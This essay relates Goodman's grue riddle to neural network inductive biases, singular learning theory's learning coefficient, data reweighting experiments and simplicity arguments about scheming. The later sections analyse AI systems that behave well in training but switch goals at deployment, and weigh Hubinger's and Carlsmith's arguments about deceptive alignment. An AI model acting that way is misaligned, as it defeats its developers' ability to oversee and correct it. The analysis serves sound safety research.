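Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether simplicity depends on language. Nelson Goodman raised the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* with two hypotheses that fit every past observation equally well but disagree about the future. Which one looks simpler depends on the vocabulary used to state them. For a neural network, the architecture may determine which hypothesis is simpler, as vocabulary does for a person.

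### Green and grue

Some generalisations gain support from their instances and others do not. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so something else must explain the difference. A predicate that supports inferences like the one about copper is called projectible.

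Goodman then invented the predicate "grue". Given some future time T, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before T, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before T. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far has been green and, because T has not yet come, also grue. The same evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two hypotheses make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after T, which are grue only if they are blue.

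An obvious objection is that the definition of "grue" mentions a time, while "green" can be defined without one. Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 that predicates fit for induction should not refer to particular times or places. Goodman answered that whether a predicate's definition mentions a time depends on which predicates the speaker takes as basic.

| Predicate | Examined before T | Not examined before T |
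|---|---|---|
| grue, for an English speaker | green | blue |
| bleen, for an English speaker | blue | green |
| green, for a speaker of the grue language | grue | bleen |
| blue, for a speaker of the grue language | bleen | grue |

For someone whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the predicate whose definition mentions T. The two sets of definitions mirror each other, so no rule about grammar or meaning can pick out "green". Mentioning a time doesn't make a hypothesis bad either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* points out that cosmologists have good hypotheses about events within 30 milliseconds of the big bang.

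### Entrenchment, natural kinds and natural properties

Goodman's solution was entrenchment. People have made far more predictions with "green", or with words that apply to the same things, than with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, Goodman favors the one with the better entrenched predicate. This rule describes how people choose but gives no reason to think they choose well. As *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes, the entrenchment of "green" might be a historical accident. A community that had always said "grue" would apply the same rule and expect blue emeralds.

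The record of "green" against similar rivals does not favor it over "grue", because a speaker of the grue language can make the same argument. The hypothesis that emeralds switch from green to blue in 1900 failed in 1900, and the same hypothesis with a switch in 1950 failed in 1950. In the grue language, the hypothesis "grue until 1950 and bleen afterwards" also failed in 1950. The speaker concludes that switches do not happen, and so expects emeralds to stay grue after T.

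Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connects the riddle with an "innate flair" for sorting things into kinds. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he suggests that natural selection produced our sense of similarity, insofar as it leads to successful predictions, and that science later replaces it with more objective standards. This explains why people find green things alike, but it does not settle the riddle, because all of that selection took place before T. Ancestors who sorted objects by grueness would have picked the same fruit and survived just as well. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, objects more broadly that no class deserves to be called the natural kinds. He thinks there are only "relevant" kinds, which are habitual, traditional or made for some purpose.

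David Lewis privileges some predicates more strongly, because his account of laws of nature requires it. He takes the laws to be the regularities in the system of truths that best balances simplicity and informativeness about the world. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, he points out that the choice of vocabulary could ruin this account. For any system S, someone could introduce a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where S holds and to nothing elsewhere. All of S then follows from the single axiom "everything is F". Lewis therefore judges simplicity only in a vocabulary whose basic terms name perfectly natural properties, such as those physicists look for. He adds that how to measure simplicity within that vocabulary remains a difficult unsolved problem.

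Natural properties would break the symmetry between green and grue if green is the more natural of the two, but it is hard to know whether it is. Lewis thinks physicists discover natural properties and laws together, by finding which properties allow a satisfactory system of laws. But before T, a physics stated in grue terms would fit all the same observations and look equally simple to its users. Lewis does not list the riddle among the problems that natural properties solve. The blog post *Naturalness and Projectibility* suggests that he found the solution too obvious to mention or thought it did not work. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* sketches a view he could have held, on which a person may project a natural property of the right kind without first having evidence that it is projectible. On that view, preferring green is a basic part of rationality, and someone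 who doubts the preference has no independent reason to accept it.

Scorzato (2025) argues in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that a solution has to explain which scientific models in general should be projected, and that dealing with the word "grue" alone would not be enough because Goodman chose it as a minimal example.

### Code length

Measuring simplicity by program length does not avoid the riddle, because the length depends on the universal machine. Suppose that on machine U the green hypothesis takes 50 bits and the grue hypothesis takes 150, because the grue program must also contain T and an instruction to swap the colours. Another machine, V, could run each program as U would and then swap green and blue in the output for every emerald first examined after T. On V, the 50-bit program prints the grue sequence and the 150-bit program prints the green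 one.

The invariance theorem does not rule out this reversal, whatever the value of T. The instruction that swaps the colours turns the green hypothesis into the grue one, and it also translates between U and V. The two hypotheses therefore differ in length by at most the length of the translation program, plus a few bits of overhead, and that difference is too small for the theorem to guarantee that both machines rank them in the same order.

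*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) replies that if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. This is true after T, but before T both vocabularies describe every observed emerald equally briefly, so a speaker of the grue language has no clumsy descriptions to notice. The essay accepts that complexity theory does not solve the riddle.

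### A green network and a grue network

The purely verbal version of the riddle does not affect the learning coefficient λ, so an English speaker and a speaker of the grue language who study the same network calculate the same λ. Renaming the network's parameters, or smoothly changing their coordinates, does not change λ. Renaming the outcomes does not change it either, because the excess loss K compares the model's distribution over colours with the true one, and translating both into the grue language leaves K the same at every parameter setting.

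The parameter-function map brings the problem back. Consider a small network that predicts an emerald's colour, with 1 for green and 0 for blue:

f = a + β³s

Here s is 0 for emeralds first examined before T and 1 for the rest. The parameter a gives the colour before T, β³ gives the change at T, and a and β are uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. Suppose half of the examples come from each side of T.

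- If all emeralds are green, the solution is a = 1 and β = 0. Up to constant factors, K is (a − 1)² + β⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.
- If all emeralds are grue, the solution is a = 1 and β = −1. Since β³ has a nonzero slope at β = −1, both parameters contribute 1/2 and λ = 1.

With a million examples, the penalty λ log n is 9.2 if emeralds are green and 13.8 if they are grue. A Bayesian learner needs 50 per cent more data to reach the same expected prediction error if emeralds are grue.

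Now suppose that a + β³s gives an emerald's grueness, with 1 for grue and 0 for bleen, and that a fixed final step converts this number to colour by leaving it unchanged before T and subtracting it from 1 after T. The grue world now requires β = 0 and the green world requires β = −1, so their learning coefficients swap.

| Examples from | True pattern | λ, colour network | λ, grueness network |
|---|---|---|---|
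| both sides of T | green | 2/3 | 1 |
| both sides of T | grue | 1 | 2/3 |
| before T only | green or grue | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both networks can produce any pair of colours between −2 and 2 for the two periods, but a random draw of the parameters makes different pairs likely in each. An engineer could get the same reversal without adding a final step by keeping the original network and recording the training labels as "grue" and "bleen". Translating the labels gives the learner a different problem unless the engineer also translates the network.

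The cube in this example is artificial. With a plain β in its place, λ would be 1 in both worlds and the network would be neutral. But an ordinary ReLU unit also favours green. Take

f = a + v · ReLU(us)

with u and v uniform between −2 and 2. Whenever u is negative, the unit stays off and the colour does not change at T, whatever the value of v. That is half of all settings. In the green world only a needs precision, so λ = 1/2. In the grue world the product vu also has to equal −1, so λ = 1. If the same network predicts grueness instead, the grue world has the lower coefficient. The ReLU unit favours an output that stays the same at T, and the choice of output determines whether that means green or grue.

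### Examples from one side of T

In Goodman's riddle nobody has seen an emerald from after T, so all the examples have s = 0. K is then ½(a − 1)² in both networks. The parameter β does not affect the loss, so every solution, green or grue, has the same loss, a local learning coefficient λ of 1/2 and multiplicity m = 1.

A Bayesian learner still makes a prediction about the next period, but that prediction comes entirely from the prior on β. After many examples, a is close to 1. In the colour network, the output for s = 1 is then nearer to green than to blue for about 70 per cent of the posterior, and the average prediction is green. In the grueness network, the output is nearer to blue for about 70 per cent of the posterior, and the average prediction is blue. A million more green emeralds wouldn't change these percentages, because β has no effect on any example from before T.

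This agrees with the no-free-lunch theorem of machine learning. All learners do equally well on inputs they have not seen when their performance is averaged equally over every possible target function. The colour network's average prediction is right in the green world and wrong in the grue world, and the reverse is true of the grueness network's. David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, relates them to David Hume's doubt about whether the past is any guide to the future. Lauc argues in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems?* that they restate Goodman's riddle instead. The two small networks fit this reading, since both extend a pattern from the past and differ only in which pattern they extend.

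### Cats, dogs and a red pixel

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes the same problem in an image classifier. A network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, then receives a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. The network may have learned to identify the animal, or it may have learned a rule that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the pixel is yellow. Both rules fit the training data, and Aaronson and colleagues consider them nearly equally easy for a neural network to represent. They add that one could parametrise the hypotheses so that the swapping rule was the natural one to express.

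They respond with a form of Occam's razor that counts features, the separate parts of the input. A hypothesis is k-sparse if it depends on at most k features. Their version of the riddle has two features, the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends only on the kind of stone. The grue version also depends on the time, so a learner restricted to one feature cannot adopt it.

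Their main theorem concerns a learner that considers only k-sparse hypotheses and finds one, h, that fits enough examples from a k-sparse truth f. With high probability, h is also accurate on any new distribution that matches the training distribution on the features that h and f use. This is because the other features cannot affect whether h and f agree, so the rate of disagreement is the same on both distributions. The extra data needed to search for the relevant features grows only logarithmically with the total number of features.

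If the learner may use two features, the rule with the swap is allowed again. The theorem then gives no guarantee for that rule on photographs with a yellow pixel, because the distribution of a feature it uses has changed. The number of features a rule uses also depends on what the features are. If a camera recorded each stone's grue-type (emerald before T and sapphire after it, or the reverse) along with the time, the grue hypothesis would depend on one feature and the green hypothesis on two.

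Aaronson and colleagues recognise that sparsity depends on the basis, and offer a version that counts dimensions of a linear subspace instead of individual features. Rotating the input doesn't change this measure, but switching to the grue language still can, because swapping two kinds of stone only after T is not a linear change of coordinates. Their argument therefore depends on its first premise, that experience always arrives through distinguished features, such as the visual and auditory channels.

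### Learned goals

The same problem arises when a developer asks what goal an AI system has learned. Let s be 0 in training and 1 once the system is deployed. "Do what is asked" then corresponds to green, and "do what is asked until deployment" corresponds to grue. A scheming system would behave in the second way, but so could a system with no plan that learned a rule that depends on s. If every training example has s = 0, both rules fit the training data perfectly. When the parameters that control behaviour after deployment have no effect in training, as with β, the two rules also have equal local coefficients.

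Which behaviour the network shows at s = 1 depends on how much of the parameter space near the trained solution leads to each kind. That amount depends on the architecture and on how the training data have changed the parameters shared between the two situations. Being the shorter phrase in English does not guarantee that "do what is asked" is the rule the network follows, because the network's parameters do not spell out English sentences.

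Emeralds also have only one rival colour in Goodman's example, whereas a system that stops doing what people ask could do many different things. Obedience could therefore be more likely than any one alternative goal and still be unlikely overall. The same is true of green in the colour network. After training on examples from before T, about 23 per cent of the posterior gives an output within 0.1 of green for s = 1, and under 2 per cent gives one within 0.1 of blue. Green is about fourteen times as likely as blue, but the remaining three quarters of the posterior gives an output close to neither.

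The analogy has limits that favour the developer. If nothing in the system's inputs differs between training and deployment, the system cannot follow a grue-like rule, because no function of those inputs can switch. Developers can also put imitations of deployment into the training data, which people cannot do with emeralds from after T. In the colour network, examples with s = 1 and the output 1 rule out β = −1. But if the system can distinguish the imitations from real deployment, a rule that switches only at real deployment still fits all the data.

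### Does the wiring settle what is basic?

Anyone can redefine a word, but a network has particular sensors, connections and starting weights. On one view, this ends the symmetry for networks. Given the architecture, the prior and the output coding, it is a matter of fact whether the change at T takes the value β = 0 or β = −1, and how much prior probability lies near each value, whichever language we use to describe them. Aaronson and colleagues' theory gives the inputs a similar role through its premise about distinguished features.

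An engineer can also find out by experiment which network needs a clock, by disconnecting the input s so that it always reads 0. The colour network with β = 0 still names the colour of every emerald correctly in a green world. The grueness network needs a clock, because its final step has to swap at the right time. If we replaced the camera with a device that reported grueness, a network would need a clock to name colours.

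On the opposing view, the wiring takes the place of Goodman's entrenched vocabulary without justifying it. Goodman accepted that English speakers treat "green" as basic and asked why they should. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* brings this question to machine learning, where researchers have to decide which detected patterns a network should project onto new cases. The paper explains our own sense that green things are alike by that sense's usefulness to our ancestors. Teney and colleagues argue that engineers choose a network's components similarly, by keeping what performed well. But if all the trials come from before T, the colour network and the grueness network perform identically, since both output a for every emerald.

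Both views can be right, because one concerns what a network will predict after T and the other concerns whether that prediction will be correct. The wiring determines the prediction, so someone forecasting the network's behaviour needs nothing more. They can even feed it s = 1 today and look at the output. But the wiring doesn't show whether the prediction is correct, and nobody can examine tomorrow's emeralds today to check. For a learned goal, the developer often wants only the forecast, because they already know which behaviour would be right. The practical difficulty is that a large network has no single input marked s, and its developers may not know which features of a real deployment would make it switch.

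## Is dependence on the training data a defect or an advantage?

Because λ depends on the true distribution, nobody can calculate it from the architecture alone. Critics of singular learning theory see this as a defect because they want a measure of complexity that they can calculate before they have the data. Defenders reply that no such measure can explain why neural networks generalise.

### VC dimension

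The standard measure that ignores the data is the VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970. For a class of classifiers that give each input one of two labels, it is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold on a line labels numbers above it 1 and numbers below it 0. Thresholds can give a single input either label, but they can't label the smaller of two inputs 1 and the larger 0, so the VC dimension of this class is 1. Writing the threshold as u³ doesn't change the VC dimension, because the class still produces the same labellings.

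If a class of classifiers has VC dimension D, then with high probability a classifier's error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most an amount of order √((D/n) log(n/D)). This bound holds for any distribution of examples and can be stated before any data arrive.

λ offers nothing similar. To predict from λ whether a network will generalise, a researcher has to know the true distribution, and a researcher who knew that would have nothing left to learn. Estimating λ from a sample avoids the circle, but anyone with a sample can also set some examples aside and measure the error on them directly. As a forecast of accuracy on the training distribution, λ therefore adds little to an ordinary test set.

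Another complaint is that the main theorems about λ assume that examples come independently from one fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect which data it receives, and Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *You Are What You Eat* that the theory will have to deal with this. A second is that the λ/n formula for prediction error covers only new examples from the training distribution. Watanabe and his colleagues found that when test inputs follow a different distribution, lower-order terms that the usual analysis ignores become important. Many worries about alignment concern such a change in distribution between training and deployment.

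These two complaints also apply to VC dimension. Its guarantee holds for any distribution, but only if the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same one, so it doesn't cover a classifier trained on outdoor photographs and tested on indoor ones. Only the first complaint, that λ is unavailable in advance, favours VC dimension.

### Random labels

A 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed the problem with ignoring the data. They trained image classifiers on pictures with real labels, then trained the same networks on the same pictures with random labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly in both cases, but they classified new pictures well only after training on the real labels. After training on random labels, they did no better than chance.

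Any bound on the gap between training error and test error that depends only on the network and the number of examples has to hold for both real and random labels. When a network fits random labels with ten equally common classes, the gap is about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least 90 points for the real labels too. Bounds based on VC dimension are of this kind. A network that can fit random labels on 50,000 pictures probably has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, and with 50,000 examples the bound then exceeds 100 per cent.

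The following model, worked here, has one VC dimension but a different λ for each set of labels. It has 100 equally common inputs, and its output for input i is

f(i) = a + vᵢ · ReLU(uᵢ)

All parameters are uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. The true outputs are 0 or 1, plus Gaussian noise. Each input has its own unit, so the model can fit any labels. Its VC dimension is 100 if we count outputs above ½ as 1.

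If all inputs have the same label, every unit can stay off. Only the parameter *a* then has to be set precisely, so λ = 1/2. Each input whose label differs from the majority needs its own unit to produce that different label, which adds 1/2 to λ.

| True labels | VC dimension | λ | λ/n for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the same | 100 | 1/2 | 0.00005 |
| five exceptions | 100 | 3 | 0.0003 |
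| 100 coin flips | 100 | about 23.5 | 0.0024 |

A Bayesian learner needs about 47 times as much data for a typical table of coin flips as for constant labels. (Here the table is fixed, so the learner can eventually memorise it. In the experiment with pictures, the labels of new pictures had no connection with anything in the training set.)

In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) describes generalisation within the training distribution as solved for Bayesian learners, though he puts "solves" in quotation marks because the result is asymptotic. The result explains why a learner does well on data for which λ is low, but it does not answer Murfet's question of why neural networks do well on the data people give them.

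Researchers can also estimate λ for a given network and dataset, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. However, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the samplers used for these estimates are not guaranteed to converge.

### Alignment as a choice of data

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment research needs a theory that depends on the data, because developers align models mainly by choosing what to train them on. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of tasks done well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it on people's preferences between answers, and constitutional AI on judgements made according to written principles. In each case, the developer changes the effective training distribution and relies on training to produce suitable internal structure. Hoogland likewise notes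 that these methods are ordinary training methods with different data.

They mainly worry that a good specification may not be enough. Suppose the intended behaviour is the unique minimum of the loss, and a shortcut gives the same results on most examples. If the shortcut has a lower local learning coefficient λ, a Bayesian learner prefers the shortcut until there are enough examples for the difference in loss to outweigh the difference in λ, as with Murfet's two minima.

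Suppose the shortcut's coefficient is lower by 100, but the shortcut fails on one example in 10,000, adding 10 units of loss each time. Its average loss is then higher by 0.001, and the learner selects the shortcut until 0.001 · n exceeds 100 log n, at about 1.4 million examples. If the developer makes the examples on which the shortcut fails ten times as common and the coefficients stay the same, the learner switches at about 117,000 examples. A measure of complexity that ignored the data would have the same value for both training sets.

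The calculation concerns Bayesian learning, and its relevance to gradient descent depends on the further hypothesis that training steps play a role like that of n. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others on transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a solution that generalised and had a lower estimated coefficient, then converged to one that memorised and had a higher estimate. This supports the predicted order. But the simpler solution was the one that generalised, so a preference for low λ can help or hinder the developer. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on questions including which algorithm training selects among those that fit the data.

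One opposing view is that trial and error will continue to be enough, as it has been for most of machine learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the history of steam engines, which engineers built by tinkering until higher pressures caused fatal explosions and made thermodynamics necessary. The history gives some support to both sides. Hoogland recounts that after a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before there was a full theory of heat.

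Even if their argument succeeds, it shows only that alignment needs some theory of how data shape a network. Whether λ is the right quantity for that theory depends on how well it predicts the effect of changing the data.

### Measuring the effect of each example

Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that works on singular learning theory, have developed a method for making such predictions. Suppose we mix a small share h of new data q′ into the training distribution q, giving (1 − h)q + hq′. An observable is any number that depends on the network's parameters, such as its loss on a set of test questions. The observable's susceptibility is the rate at which its posterior average changes with h, divided by nβ, where β is the inverse temperature. This susceptibility equals minus the covariance, across samples from the original posterior, between the observable and the extra loss on q′ compared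 with q. Researchers can therefore estimate it without retraining the network.

For example, let the loss be ½w² on ordinary data and ½(w − 3)² on one new example, with a flat prior. The posterior for w has mean 0 and variance 1/(nβ). The new example's loss minus the ordinary loss is 4.5 − 3w. Its covariance with w is −3/(nβ), so the susceptibility of w is 3/(nβ). A direct calculation agrees up to the factor 1/(nβ), since mixing in a share h of the new example moves the minimum of the loss from w = 0 to w = 3h. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses a similar covariance to measure the influence of single training examples.

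Researchers can use susceptibilities to study a network or to change it. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used them to study Pythia-14M, a small language model, and grouped its responses into 510 interpretable clusters. About half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, treat dependence on the training data as an advantage. They arrange the susceptibilities of several observables to many training examples in a matrix χ. A small reweighting dh of the examples changes the observables by χ dh, up to a constant factor. They choose the change they want and use the pseudoinverse of χ to find the smallest reweighting that produces it, to first order.

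Their first target was the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. After "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit helps predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. In a transformer with three million parameters, they multiplied the loss on the tokens most closely tied to this circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. With a multiplier of 0, the circuit hardly formed. With 2 or 4, it formed earlier than usual. Models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads, while ordinary models typically had one and sometimes two.

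### Choosing between two algorithms

In the second experiment, which targeted λ itself, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. Two rules classify all the training data correctly. Nested checks the nesting, while Equal-Count checks only that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The rules give different answers on strings such as "))((", which do not appear in the training data. Accuracy on these strings is near 1 for a network that has learned Nested and near 0 for one that has learned Equal-Count.

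Researchers used susceptibilities to identify training strings that should raise the estimated learning coefficient of one solution more than that of the other. They then generated more strings of each type and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Effect on the estimates | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
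| More "almost nested" strings | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. This is strong evidence that a developer can change how a network treats unfamiliar inputs by adding familiar ones, on which the two rules agree. The other dataset also moved the networks in the intended direction, but it lowered the estimates when it should have raised one of them. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order approximation to be accurate.

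Although the estimates fell, the true coefficients λ cannot have fallen if the networks fit every example exactly and the new data still contain the old kinds of string. Under those conditions, changing the frequencies leaves λ the same, and extending the support cannot lower it. The sampler's estimate does depend on the frequencies because the sampler works at a finite resolution, as in the earlier model with one rare input. Patterning may therefore work by changing what the sampler measures at that resolution rather than λ.

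### Debiasing a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. Such models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers, partly because people chose the longer answer in 56 to 63 per cent of the comparisons in open preference datasets.

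RM-Bench, a test for reward models, measures this bias. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in its Easy questions, the wrong answer is in its Hard questions, and the styles match in its Normal questions. Wang and colleagues aimed for a higher loss on Easy questions and a lower loss on Hard ones, calculated a weight for each training pair, and retrained. They also tried a finer target, with fifteen observables that separated the questions by subject. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over five runs.

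| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, the gap between Easy and Hard questions fell from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. It did not become more accurate overall, because it lost about as much on Easy questions as it gained on Hard ones. The observables came from RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, and accuracy there fell with both targets. The gain on Hard questions is similar to the best gain from SteerRM, a method that needs no retraining, which was 13.2 points on a different model.

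The reweighting also made the model worse at recognising good answers to safety-related questions that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation.

The example weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model also reduced the bias in the 2- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, but they worked only partly on Llama 3.1, which has a different architecture. Hoogland argues that data matter more than architecture because different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. The transfer within the Gemma family fits his view, but the weaker transfer to Llama suggests that some of what the weights capture is specific to the model. These results do not test whether λ agrees between architectures, because the observables were benchmark losses.

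### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that results like these do not confirm singular learning theory. He accepts that its formulas hold for any fixed network given enough training examples. But the number needed may grow exponentially with the number of parameters, in which case a large network would never be trained on enough. He also points out that the formulas require exact singularities, which a tiny imperfection in the fit can remove.

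In the earlier model f(x) = w²x, for example, a true slope of 0.0001 instead of 0 raises λ from 1/4 to 1/2. But until n reaches about 10⁸, the slope is too small to distinguish from zero, and the low-loss volume shrinks as if λ were still 1/4. With only one such parameter, a researcher can at least say which exponent applies at a given n.

A model with many parameters may have no single exponent that holds across sample sizes. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights of this kind, each acting on its own input, with true slopes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁶ to 1. At a million examples, about half the slopes are distinguishable from zero, and the volume shrinks with an exponent of about 375. The exponent keeps rising toward its limit of 500 until n is around 10¹².

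Vaintrob thinks the singular values of real weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each direction, tend to fall off gradually as a power law. No gap separates the large values from those that are effectively zero. He finds that treating the small ones as exactly zero therefore gives the wrong free energy for a linear network that has to reproduce such a matrix.

His other example is a network that learns modular addition. A mean-field calculation, which treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a common distribution, predicts the network's behaviour well. The leading part of the free energy comes from this whole distribution rather than from the neighbourhood of any singularity. The coefficient it implies is an integral whose value may be irrational, whereas λ is always rational.

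The objection does not undermine the sampling methods. Vaintrob praises the work on susceptibilities and proposes calling it a thermodynamic interpretation of machine learning, because it measures how a posterior responds to changes and needs no singularities. The bracket experiment fits this description, since the estimates changed in a way that exact coefficients could not. Murfet had told Filan that it was unclear whether the phase transitions the theory predicts matter in very large models, although his group had found four or five distinct stages in the training of a transformer with three million parameters.

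### Which uses need independence?

A guarantee given before training has to hold for any training data, so it needs a measure that does not depend on the data, such as VC dimension. For large networks, the resulting bound is too weak to be useful. A guarantee about deployment can take the trained solution into account, but it must not depend on how often each input occurred in training, which is why Bushnaq's bound uses the worst case over inputs. λ cannot support a claim that one goal is simpler than another whatever the training data, because λ itself depends on those data.

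To explain why a network generalised from one dataset but not another, a researcher needs a measure that differs between the two datasets. The researcher can also use such a measure to track a single network through training, but must keep the dataset fixed. Otherwise, a change in the estimate could come from either the network or the data.

Of the uses for a complexity measure, choosing training data requires the most dependence on the data. VC dimension has zero susceptibility to every example, so it gives a developer no reason to prefer one dataset to another. λ has a milder form of this problem, because for exact solutions it depends on which inputs occur but not on how often. Developers often adjust the proportions of data they already have, and an estimate at finite resolution is more useful for this than the exact coefficient.

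## Does relative complexity undermine or strengthen simplicity arguments about scheming?

One of the main arguments that training could produce scheming AI systems depends on a premise about which goals are simpler. It concerns systems that can plan and know they are in training. Such a system might behave well because it has the goal its developers intended, or because it is scheming to protect some other long-term goal until it can act on it. Both kinds of system may perform equally well in training, so performance does not determine which one training produces.

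### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that the outcome then depends on the inductive biases of training. He compares a schemer with two kinds of well-behaved system. One has the developers' goal built in. The other has a goal that points to whatever its developers want, and it uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is.

Hubinger treats a system's complexity as the sum of the complexities of its world model, planning method and goal. All three systems need much the same world model and planning method, so only their goals differ in complexity. A built-in goal has to contain everything the developers want, and a pointer has to pick out the right target in every training situation, so both become more complex as the developers' objective does. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal whatever the developers want,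 so it is the simplest of the three when their objective is complicated enough.

The core of the argument has six steps:

1. Training produces a system that plans, understands its situation and performs about as well as possible.
2. Many goals would lead such a system to perform well as a means to something else, but few would lead it to perform well for its own sake.
3. The simplest goal that makes a system a schemer is simpler than the simplest goal that makes it a well-behaved non-schemer. (A complexity measure enters here.)
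4. The two systems are equally complex in all other respects. (The measure enters again, along with the assumption that the complexities of the parts add up.)
5. Among systems that perform equally well, training favours simpler ones. (The same measure has to appear here.)
6. Training therefore favours schemers.

The simplicity argument for scheming works only if "simpler" means the same thing throughout. If it means a shorter program, a schemer's goal is plausibly simpler, because "make paperclips" is a short instruction, but it is less clear that training favours short programs. If it means more weight in the network's prior over functions, it is more plausible that training favours simplicity, but nobody has shown that schemers have more weight.

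Hubinger intends this argument for the case where training reaches much the same solution by any route. If the route matters, he argues separately that turning a rough early goal into a long-term one is a small change that improves performance immediately, because the system then does whatever it knows its trainers want. Which changes are small also depends on the architecture, since replacing a weight with the cube of a new parameter changes how gradient descent moves.

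### Three meanings of simplicity

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a planning system somewhat better than humans that developers train with standard methods on varied real-world tasks. He puts the probability that it performs well largely in order to gain power later at about 25 per cent. He gives simplicity arguments little independent weight in that estimate, partly because people use the word in at least three ways:

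- Re-writing simplicity is the length of a program that does what the network does, in a language such as Python. This is Hubinger's notion, and it is close to Kolmogorov complexity.
- Parameter simplicity is the number of the network's own parameters that an algorithm uses.
- Trivial simplicity is just high prior probability under another name.

Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity, because it does not require choosing a programming language. It also explains why training would favour simple goals, since parameters that the goal does not use can improve performance elsewhere. Of the three notions, it is the closest to λ, although λ also depends on how precisely the parameters must be set.

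In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model could save by being a schemer. If 1 per cent of a trillion-parameter model represents at least 10,000 concepts like honesty, each takes at most about a million parameters. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to know what its developers want in order to imitate it. It can therefore save parameters only by pointing its goal at a different concept. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to name any of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

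The size of the advantage depends on why training favours simplicity as well as on how we measure it. If training favours simplicity because it frees capacity for other tasks, a difference of fifty parameters is negligible. But for a Bayesian learner whose prior halves with every extra bit, a difference of 50 bits corresponds to odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1.

Carlsmith also doubts what the argument predicts. If training selected strongly for the simplest long-term goal, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, which had no role in its training. One could reply that goals prominent in training are simpler for the network to adopt, but this would also favour the developers' intended goal, which is especially prominent.

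### Counting goals

Carlsmith gives more weight to an argument from numbers. The strict form rests on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any system that performs well. Schemers can have so many more goals that training would then probably produce one. Carlsmith doubts this assumption, since a diner who prefers Mexican food may choose a Mexican restaurant even in a city with ten times as many Chinese ones. He relies instead on what he calls a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it.

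Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. If every function that fits those examples were equally likely, the network would have got only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right.

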